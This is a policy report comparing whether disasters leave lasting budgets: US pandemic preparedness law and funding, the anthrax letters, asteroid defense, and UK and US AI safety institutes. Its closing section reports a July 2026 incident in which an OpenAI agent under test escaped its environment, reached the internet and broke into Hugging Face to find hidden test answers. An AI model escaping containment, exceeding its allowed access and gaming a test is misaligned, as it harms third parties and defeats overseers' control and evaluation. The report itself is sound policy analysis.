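The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main US preparedness law, expired in 2023, a few months after the government ended the COVID-19 public health emergency. Congress had passed it in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. It authorizes the stockpile, the hospital grants, CDC's grants to state health departments, and much of the government's work on medical countermeasures.

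Congress nearly renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) in December 2024. Negotiators put a renewal into a large spending package, then removed it along with many other measures after President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, blames the earlier delays on the bill's length and more urgent fights over funding the government. Murphy writes for the association of state health officials, whose members receive many of the law's grants and want it renewed.

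Funding continued after the law expired, because Congress can fund a program whose authorization has lapsed. BARDA's budget rose from $950 million to $1,050 million in the next three years. But the expiry left many of the programs dependent on short extensions in temporary spending bills, which made it harder for companies and health departments to plan. By not passing a new law, Congress also missed a chance to revise the programs in light of COVID-19.

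Representatives Neal Dunn, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took over the effort in 2026. They collected suggestions in the spring and introduced a bill on November 24, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). In statements issued with the bill, Trahan cited measles and flu, while Dunn cited new Ebola strains, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Neither statement mentioned COVID-19. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

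The administration has meanwhile been moving responsibility for disasters from the federal government to the states. At a meeting Murphy describes, Andy Pickett, who runs emergency preparedness for Pennsylvania's health department, said states would need time and clear federal instructions to build their own stockpiles. They would also need steady grants, including the hospital money the administration wants to end.

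### Money from other governments

Other governments also created new institutions and then gave them less money than their designers had wanted. In 2021 a panel appointed by the G20 called for an international fund that would spend $10 billion a year on preparedness. This led to the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained health workers. The World Bank hosts the fund, which began work in 2022.

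Governments and foundations pledged about $2 billion to start the fund. This total covered several years but was only a fifth of what the panel had wanted for each year. By the end of 2024 the fund had awarded $885 million in grants, but it had paid out less than that because countries receive the money over about three years.

Governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017, before COVID-19, to finance vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown that promising vaccines could sit unfinished for lack of a market. For 2022 to 2026, CEPI sought $3.5 billion, partly to make it possible to develop a vaccine within 100 days. At a conference in London in March 2022, donors pledged a little over $1.5 billion.

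The European Union did more to build preparedness into its regular budget. In September 2021 it set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department of the European Commission with some of BARDA's tasks. The Commission gave it €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, including €1.3 billion for the first year. But part of HERA's money comes from the EU's general health program. In February 2024 EU leaders cut €1 billion from that program, out of about €5.3 billion, to help pay for other priorities such as aid to Ukraine.

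These institutions still exist and did not depend on a single emergency payment. But pledges to the Pandemic Fund and CEPI expire every few years, and both have to persuade donors again, usually when fewer people are worried about pandemics.

### "Panic and neglect"

Health experts often describe this history as a cycle of "panic and neglect". Governments spend heavily while an outbreak frightens them, then lose interest and let their defenses weaken until the next one. The World Bank helped popularize the phrase after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. At the meeting that Murphy describes, former CDC director Julie Gerberding similarly criticized "boom and bust" funding, though she noted that the country's public health infrastructure had improved after COVID-19.

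Before COVID-19, the emergency money that passed through CDC for outbreaks included about $2 billion for the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, $1.8 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $394 million for Zika in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. CDC's core budget hardly changed during these years.

After Zika, Congress tried to prepare for the next emergency. In 2018 it created a reserve fund that CDC can use as soon as a dangerous outbreak begins, without waiting for a supplemental appropriation. An older emergency fund with a similar purpose held only $56,508 by 2026 because Congress had not added to it for many years. The new fund had $541 million available in March 2026, but Congress had put in $600 million through COVID-19 relief laws and only $275 million through regular appropriations over eight years.

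Spending after COVID-19 fits this pattern less well. If neglect means that spending returns to its old level, that had not happened in the United States six years after the pandemic began. In 2026 BARDA's budget was almost twice its 2019 level, the stockpile's was two thirds higher, and Congress had just refused to cut either. CDC's core budget kept the increases of 2022 and 2023, although inflation had offset them.

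The administration's 2027 request would come much closer to completing the cycle. Even counting the salaries that would move to another budget line, the four ASPR programs would receive at most 16% more than in 2019. That is much less than the rise in prices, so they could buy less than before COVID-19. Whether that happens depends on Congress, which so far seems willing to protect funding for countermeasures but divided over funding for hospitals.

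Some people use "neglect" more loosely, to mean that governments spend less than experts think they should. The $33.5 billion gap supports that claim, but it is a poor test of the cycle of panic and neglect. ASPR says appropriations for this work have never met all the requirements, so there would have been a gap during the panic too.

Budgets can also stay level while the work they fund stops. In August 2025 HHS canceled 22 BARDA projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccines approved in the United States. By May 2026 the department had also terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither action reduced what Congress had appropriated for the year.

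The next large loss of funding will come on November 30, 2027, at the end of the five-year grants that CDC began with American Rescue Plan money. The grants have averaged about $1 billion a year and have helped health departments hire staff and replace old data systems. The regular budget provides $360 million a year for the same purpose, and House appropriators have proposed $370 million for 2027.

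## Why did some shocks leave lasting budgets and others not?

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and five years later the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had about $3.8 billion a year more for biodefense. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but five years later four of the main US pandemic preparedness programs had only about $1 billion a year more, and over half of that increase kept up with inflation. The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference. The anthrax letters came from a human attacker, both parties wanted to respond, and the administration quickly put the new spending into its regular budget request. These factors probably all helped, but four events are too few to show how much each one mattered.

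### The four events compared

For the two space events, the last column shows NASA's spending on asteroid searches or planetary defense. For the anthrax letters, it shows HHS's biodefense budget, and for COVID-19, it shows the combined budget of BARDA, Project BioShield, the national stockpile and hospital preparedness.

| Event | Harm | Funding trend before | Who asked for more | Base or one-off | Level five years later |
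|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker-Levy 9, 1994 | None on Earth | Very low: less than $500,000 in 1993 | Scientists and the House science committee, but NASA declined in 1995 | Small base increase in 1998 | About $3 million |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, at least 13 others ill | Rising but slowing: $16 million in 1998, $294 million in 2001 | The administration, and senators of both parties who wanted more | Emergency money, then base | $4.1 billion |
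| Chelyabinsk, 2013 | More than 1,600 injured | Rising fast: requests of $4 million for 2010 and $20 million for 2011 | NASA, mainly to find a destination for astronauts | Base for searches, project money for spacecraft | Roughly $50 million, then $150 million a year later |
| COVID-19, 2020 | More than 1 million US deaths | Slow growth at BARDA, little at CDC | The White House, but Congress refused most of it | Mostly one-off, with modest base increases | $3.1 billion, up from $2.2 billion in 2019 |

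A high budget five years after an event doesn't prove that the event raised it. NASA would probably have received most of the money in the Chelyabinsk row anyway.

The starting points also differed. HHS had only a small biodefense program in 2001, so there was a lot to build. Three of the four programs in the COVID-19 row (BARDA, BioShield and hospital preparedness) began after the anthrax letters, so by the time of the pandemic the country had already paid for much of what an alarmed government might set up. This makes the contrast less surprising, but the White House still thought in 2021 that the country needed another $65.3 billion, and Congress provided almost none of it.

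### A human attacker and a threatened Congress

Only the anthrax letters came from a human enemy. Legislators had just approved a large emergency sum to fight terrorism, and they could treat biodefense as part of that fight. They also had reason to fear that the attacker would strike again.

A much larger comparison supports this explanation, at least as it applies to attention. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, compiled 4,725 disasters, terrorist attacks and armed conflicts outside the European Union between 1975 and 2012 and checked which of them EU heads of government had discussed in the official conclusions of their summits. They had discussed 97, or about 2%. The share was 7.2% for violent acts and 0.5% for natural disasters and industrial accidents.

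Part of that gap probably comes from how Alexandrova counted. Each year of an armed conflict was one entry, so leaders had months of fighting to respond to. Wars also affect foreign policy in ways that floods usually don't, and leaders can issue a summit statement without spending money.

There is some evidence that governments also spend more readily on threats from enemies. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that U.S. federal spending on preparation for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. They attribute the fall to a shift in priorities toward terrorism. When grants to fire departments are included, most of which were related to terrorism, spending rises instead, from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

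Having an enemy to blame does not guarantee a lasting budget, however. The 1984 salad-bar poisonings in Oregon brought no comparable response, partly because the authorities did not recognize them as an attack at the time. Money for terrorism preparedness can also shrink once the fear fades. Congress cut homeland security grants to the states in fiscal 2011 and 2012, and NEMA's *2020 Homeland Security Grant ROI Report* (2023) describes a survey in which many states said they were losing capabilities as a result. NEMA represents state emergency managers, who wanted the grants restored, but they had little reason to invent the cuts.

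The letters also threatened members of Congress directly, which was unusual and may have made legislators more generous. But Congress was already considering about $1.4 billion for HHS before anyone knew about the letters. Many legislators also caught COVID-19, and Representative Ron Wright of Texas, who also had cancer, died after contracting it in early 2021. If personal danger were enough to produce lasting budgets, the pandemic should have led to more lasting funding than it did.

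### Plans, agencies and contractors

HHS could spend money quickly in 2001 because it already had a stockpile, grants to states and a laboratory network. Similarly, Birkland found in a 2004 study that the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had already led officials to debate many of the aviation security measures that Congress adopted after September 11.

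A plan does not bring money by itself. Astronomers had a costed plan two years before the comet hit Jupiter and a much cheaper one a year afterward, and NASA turned down both. In the COVID-19 case, the White House did not publish its main plan until 18 months after the pandemic began, but Congress had it in time for Build Back Better and still provided no money. Having a plan ready seems to affect how fast a government can act more than whether it acts.

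Agency preferences mattered more in the space cases, where Dreier found that planetary defense grew when it was useful to other parts of NASA. They don't explain why the anthrax letters and COVID-19 affected budgets differently, because health agencies wanted more money both times and the White House requested it for them.

Contractors and laboratories can keep a program going after the alarm has passed, as the Applied Physics Laboratory did by lobbying for DART. The staff of the biodefense laboratories built after 2001 also had an interest in further funding. Most of them arrived after the original increase, so they could not have caused it, but they may have helped preserve it.

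Spending on products has held up better than spending on local staff, both in the years after the letters and since COVID-19. Lobbying by companies may be one reason. Another may be that many legislators see vaccines as a federal responsibility and hospitals as the responsibility of states and private owners. States and hospitals have lobbyists too, so having an organized group that wants the money is not enough to sustain a budget.

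### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians may have little to gain from preparedness. Healy and Malhotra tested this with the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every US county, they compiled the vote share of the party that held the presidency, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They counted crop-loss payments and debris removal as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness.

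Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote changed from one election to the next as its disaster spending changed, because some counties always vote Republican or always flood, which would make comparisons between counties misleading. They also controlled for national swings, damage, and the party's previous vote in the county.

"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the government started and finished the projects within one presidential term.

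Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. When the government spent 1% more on it over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra preparedness cost $6.7 million. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one four-year cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate the total at about $15 when they count later cycles, discounted for interest and for projects wearing out.

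These estimates are not very precise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13 of damage prevented per dollar in the first cycle. They are also averages for past projects, and the next project might be less valuable if the government had already chosen the best ones. Still, the government spent very little on preparedness, averaging $195 million a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

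Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers, and not grants to local governments for clearing debris. This fits the COVID-19 relief laws, which spent far more on helping households and businesses than on preparing for the next pandemic. It fits the response to the anthrax letters less well. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that governments don't neglect every kind of preparedness, and suggest that airport security did well after September 11 because it is so visible. But the budget for the vaccine stockpile also lasted, even though few voters see the stockpile.

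Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. They also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

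People may answer surveys more responsibly than they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures on natural disaster prevention on general election ballots. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures referred to voters over a similar period. The sample is small, and supporters sometimes timed the vote to follow a disaster. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californians voted for $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds, and the official argument for the measure cited the hurricane.

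The two studies can be reconciled. Survey respondents learned exactly what the governor had spent and why, whereas real voters hear a lot about relief after a disaster and almost nothing about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of information may explain why voters don't reward presidents for prevention, and they cite research showing that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about it. Either way, an official who wanted to be re-elected would have little incentive to spend on prevention.

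### Parties, fatigue and emergency money

Both parties supported the biodefense increase in 2001, and Senators Kennedy and Frist wrote their bill together. But in 2021, Democrats put preparedness money into Build Back Better, a bill Republicans opposed as a whole, and the money was lost when the bill failed.

Partisan conflict therefore probably cost preparedness a lot of money, though the parties were mostly fighting about other things. BARDA and the stockpile did better in regular spending bills, which normally need votes from both parties. Ordinary Republican voters were not especially hostile to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues found that a majority of Trump voters thought the government should have spent more on pandemic preparedness before COVID-19. But agreement between the parties does not guarantee money. In 1995, Congress did not fund the asteroid survey even though no member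 opposed it.

Fatigue is harder to measure. Gilens and colleagues repeated their questions in 2023, when people were thinking much less about COVID-19. Support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief. Concern can fade much further in a place that a disaster has hit. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference in questions exaggerates the fall, but it was probably still large.

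Legislators may have tired of the pandemic sooner than the public. In March 2022 Congress would not fund more COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, although the immediate dispute was about where the money would come from. The anthrax attacks, by contrast, ended within weeks, and Congress agreed on the first large funding increase before fatigue could set in.

Finally, funding that starts as emergency money can still last, as it did after the anthrax letters. Much of the first increase began as an emergency request, but within weeks of signing it into law, President Bush asked for even more in the regular budget for 2003. The Biden administration did not make its largest preparedness request in a regular budget until March 2022, two years after the first COVID-19 relief law. Emergency money may be a good start if someone quickly asks Congress to continue it. A long emergency makes that harder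 because the response keeps needing more money.

The letters were a deliberate attack that frightened legislators, and they came weeks after the deadliest terrorist attack in American history. The response had support from both parties, existing programs to expand and a prompt regular budget request. No other event in the table had this combination, so there are too few events to tell which of these factors made the funding last. The comparison can only rule out some simple claims, such as that a ready plan or a high death toll is enough to produce a lasting budget.

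### What a fair sample would contain

People tend to remember disasters that led to change, so these four famous events cannot show how often shocks fail to change spending. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) criticize research on crises and policy more broadly, arguing that explaining each case by its own circumstances makes it hard to find patterns that hold across many cases.

To build a fair sample, researchers would list every event of a certain kind, including those hardly anyone noticed, before looking at what governments did next. For each event, they would need budgets for several years before and at least five years after, with one-off money kept separate from the base budget. They would also need budgets for similar programs that no disaster had affected, to see how spending was changing anyway.

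Birkland studied attention in a similar way, comparing series of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States rather than a few famous disasters. He found that each type led to a different kind of politics. In lecture slides on the study, he lists what made a disaster attract more attention: news coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spread, how many groups spoke up, and their attitudes toward existing policy.

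Birkland's model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes. Earthquakes have an organized community of scientists and engineers who use each one to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them. Asteroids also have such a community, which may help explain why a comet that harmed nobody on Earth still produced a detailed plan. But Birkland studied the agenda of Congress, so his results cannot show whether budgets rose.

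Researchers at Oregon State University examined 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017. They found that local policy changed more when more people died and news coverage was heavier, according to Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020). *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift* compares two centuries of Swiss floods. A long series from one country like this is a good model for a fair sample because it includes the floods that did not lead to new policy.

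The largest study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found that countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve their disaster policies more than other countries. It used a database of 10,976 natural hazard events to identify which of 85 countries had suffered more than usual between 2007 and 2011, then checked whether each country's policies improved over the next four years. Japan reported no change despite the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of 2011, while Chile, which had also suffered unusually high losses, reported one of the largest improvements.

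About three quarters of the countries reported better policies, whether or not they had suffered unusual disasters. Someone who studied only one country after a flood could easily have credited the flood with the improvement. However, the governments scored their own progress, from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, and some may have been too generous. Nohrstedt and colleagues also could not detect changes outside disaster policy, such as Japan's move away from nuclear power.

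Healy and Malhotra come closest to answering the question about budgets. Across more than 15,000 county-election pairs, federal relief rose when a county suffered more damage, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. This suggests that the typical disaster brings a county help with recovery but little extra protection against the next one. Their method removed national changes from the data, so it could not detect a shock that raised spending across the whole country, as the anthrax letters did.

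None of these studies followed the budgets of asteroid, biodefense or pandemic programs. A fair sample for those fields would have to include the 2018 meteor explosion over the Bering Sea, the 1984 salmonella attack and the many outbreaks that never became pandemics. Spending probably didn't change after most of these events.

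## How did AI safety first get government money?

Governments began paying for AI safety work in 2023, without any AI disaster to prompt them. Britain promised £100 million that April, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million a year later. Both programs kept most of their money when politicians lost interest in 2025. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a model from general release because of its hacking ability. The US government responded within two months with orders and restrictions, but no new money.

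### ChatGPT and the first programs

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Researchers had warned about advanced AI for years, but few governments had paid attention. The chatbot let officials, journalists and voters try the technology themselves, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within two months.

Two open letters followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

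The British government announced a taskforce on AI in March, before the first letter, and set its initial funding at £100 million on April 24, before the second. So the letters don't explain the British money, though they did make it respectable to worry about AI. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt AI safely, and modeled it on the group that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines.

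The letters may have had more influence on how the taskforce spent the money. That summer the taskforce shifted toward testing models for dangers under a new chairman, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times against a race to build "God-like AI". In November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

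The United States acted at almost the same time. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Two days later, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. The institute had no money of its own until March 2024, when Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in NIST's budget.

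### What the two institutes received

The British figures for years after the first two come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025). British budget years begin in April, and American ones the previous October.

| Budget year | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | £100 million as the initial promise | Nothing in 2023, up to $10 million in 2024 |
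| 2025 | £66 million | $10 million |
| 2026 | £60 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | £60 million (planned) | $27 million (requested) |
| 2028 and 2029 | £60 million a year (planned) | No figure yet |

In June 2025 the British government promised the institute £240 million over four years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That was £60 million a year, 9% less than the institute was already getting. DSIT described the sum as enough to maintain current operations. At 2% inflation, the institute could buy about a sixth less in 2029 than in 2025. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million.

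The American institute's budget was much smaller, and was nearly smaller still. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, traces the money up to November 2025. Congress did not pass new spending bills for 2025, so NIST kept the previous year's amounts, including the $10 million. In July 2024 the institute also won $10 million from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. But agencies usually have to repay that fund within five years, so the award was more like a loan. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of the award and repaid 20%.

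Britain's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate of late 2026, so Britain was spending eight times as much on its institute as the United States, with a fifth of the population. Canada's 2024 budget promised C$50 million over five years for a similar institute, or roughly US$7 million a year, close to the American figure. According to Egan and colleagues, private companies and investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, nearly 11,000 times what Congress gave the American institute.

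### The cooling of 2025

Political interest faded quickly after the change of government in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. In February 2025 France hosted the next big meeting in the series that Sunak had started, and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, uses the summit's new name to illustrate how far interest had fallen.

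Both institutes soon dropped the word "safety" from their names as well. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the middle of the year.

Their names changed, but their budgets changed much less. The administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by almost a third for 2026, and the Senate proposed $6 million for CAISI. In January 2026, Congress settled on up to $10 million for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

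CAISI probably survived because its work suited the new administration too. A government that cares mostly about competing with China still wants to know what Chinese models can do and whether American ones are a security risk. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave CAISI several new tasks. Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank on extreme risks, recommended looking for this kind of overlap, as long as the other benefits were real. Planetary defense had also grown by being useful to people at NASA who had other priorities.

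Whittlestone also advised having proposals ready for when a startling new capability or a serious failure revived interest in AI safety. Egan and colleagues had already published one in November 2025, an itemized budget for CAISI totaling $59.2 million a year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could fix their software before others had similar models.

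The US government's attitude toward testing changed within weeks. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and computer security. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets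 them. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

Mythos was probably a major reason for the order. Trump signed it about two months after Anthropic's announcement, and nearly all of it concerns hacking, though he did not name Mythos in it.

The order provided no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies had to rely on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Trump told his budget office to find out whether existing grant programs had money for research on using AI to detect software flaws.

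The government's next step, imposing export controls, cost it even less. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards, for general use. Within days the government, citing national security, imposed the controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

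### CAISI stops publishing

The new interest in AI testing helped CAISI less than its supporters might have expected. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration disliked, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation.

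The Wall Street Journal first reported on June 9, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI that month to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. On June 26 Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about the pause. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI for exposing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asks the administration to let it publish "to the extent possible". Budd relied on the Journal's report, so his letter is not independent confirmation of the instruction. But the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader.

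The pause contradicted the administration's own budget. In April, the administration had asked Congress for $5 million for CAISI to research and publish evaluations of leading models. Two months later, Trump's order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the new tests and gave NIST only a consulting role. Officials seem to have concluded because of Mythos that testing mattered but was too sensitive to leave to a small civilian office.

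### The June committee vote

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would write CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed and that the right number would be clearer when the bill was ready for the full House.

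The chairman, Brian Babin, also a Republican, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI's funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". But he did not want the amount to endanger the bill, and promised to work with the sponsors on it.

The House Science Committee did give CAISI more work. According to its record of the meeting, members agreed by voice vote that CAISI should develop standards for AI agents, support research on explaining how models reach their answers, and study AI systems that do AI research on their own. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

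Even a successful amendment would not have provided any money, because the bill only authorizes spending. Its $20 million is also less than the administration had already requested for 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing, puts that request at $27 million for CAISI, with 34 new positions for AI work at NIST. If the bill passed unchanged, appropriators who wanted to spend less could cite the lower figure.

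| Proposal or decision | Yearly amount for CAISI | Status at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million | Law |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | Approved by committee |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | Before Congress |
| Egan and colleagues' budget | $59.2 million | Think tank proposal |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn |

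Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a much broader AI bill that would establish CAISI in law and override many state AI laws. Including CAISI in a larger bill could bring it more attention, but it could also make the center's future depend on a dispute over other parts of the bill, which is how pandemic preparedness lost its funding in Build Back Better.

### Did Mythos bring CAISI more money?

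By the end of June, Congress had not appropriated any additional money for CAISI in response to Mythos. The $27 million request would end three years of flat funding, but Mythos probably had little influence on it. The White House published the request in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos, and NIST had probably proposed it the previous autumn. FedScoop (2026) reported that in January Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

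The stated reasons also point to older priorities. The administration justified the increase by citing its AI Action Plan and the need for American dominance over foreign competitors, though part of the money would pay for identifying security threats. Twenty-six companies, universities and advocacy groups asked House appropriators on April 21 for more money for NIST and CAISI. Their letter, ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), bases its case mostly on competitiveness and public trust and does not mention Mythos.

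The proposed increase would go into CAISI's regular budget, so it would be more likely to last than an emergency payment. But the administration wanted to shrink other NIST programs, cutting the agency's total budget by 54%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two thirds of the cut was one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026, but without them the cut would still be 28%. Work on quantum technology would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. Those programs have supporters too, and Congress had refused a large cut to NIST the year before.

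Mythos may have had more influence on the committee in June. The $100 million authorization was five times what Obernolte's bill offered, and Babin linked the bill to protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. But Babin also talked about China, and Obernolte had been interested in CAISI's funding since at least January. Whether Mythos raised the budget in the long run will not be clear until 2031.

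There has been more time to see whether the money that followed ChatGPT would last. Britain had no comparable testing program before 2023, so earlier growth can't explain the £100 million. The government wanted a competitive AI industry as well as safety, but it turned the initial sum into a regular budget. In late 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release, the British institute should still have at least £60 million a year. In the United States, $10 million also became the regular amount, though it is very small.

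### Can a product launch be a focusing event?

ChatGPT fits Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event better than Birkland's stricter one. Like Kingdon's example of the CAT scanner, it was a new product that came to stand for a larger problem. But it did little obvious damage at first, and most people who tried it saw it as a clever writing tool. Experts had to explain why it might lead to something dangerous. ChatGPT is probably better described as having helped open a policy window for people who already had concerns and proposals.

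Mythos comes closer to Birkland's definition. A model that can break into software reveals possible harm much more directly than a chatbot does, and the companies, banks and hospitals that depend on that software are an identifiable group with a shared stake. Mythos can still qualify without having caused damage, as the comet that hit Jupiter did.

The harder problem is that a company schedules its own launches, which gives it a head start that Birkland's definition of a focusing event rules out. Anthropic knew about Mythos first, chose when to announce it, and wrote the first description of the danger. It also benefits commercially when people believe its models are powerful. Officials could therefore suspect the company of exaggerating in a way they could not after the anthrax letters. An administration that already distrusted Anthropic had even more reason to suspect this.

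## Did money follow the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026?

By early December 2026, the Hugging Face break-in had brought no new money for AI safety in the United States. Members of Congress had held hearings, introduced bills and founded a caucus, but Congress had not passed an appropriation in response. A group of House members proposed a $100 million program to protect water systems and other infrastructure from hackers, not to make AI models safer. In October, the British government promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, although the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in was the reason.

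### What happened

Hugging Face runs an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could exploit known software flaws. To see everything the models could do, the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, an agent running on these models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the hidden answers to the test.

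Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company said it had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public and had informed law enforcement. OpenAI's role was public within a week, and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

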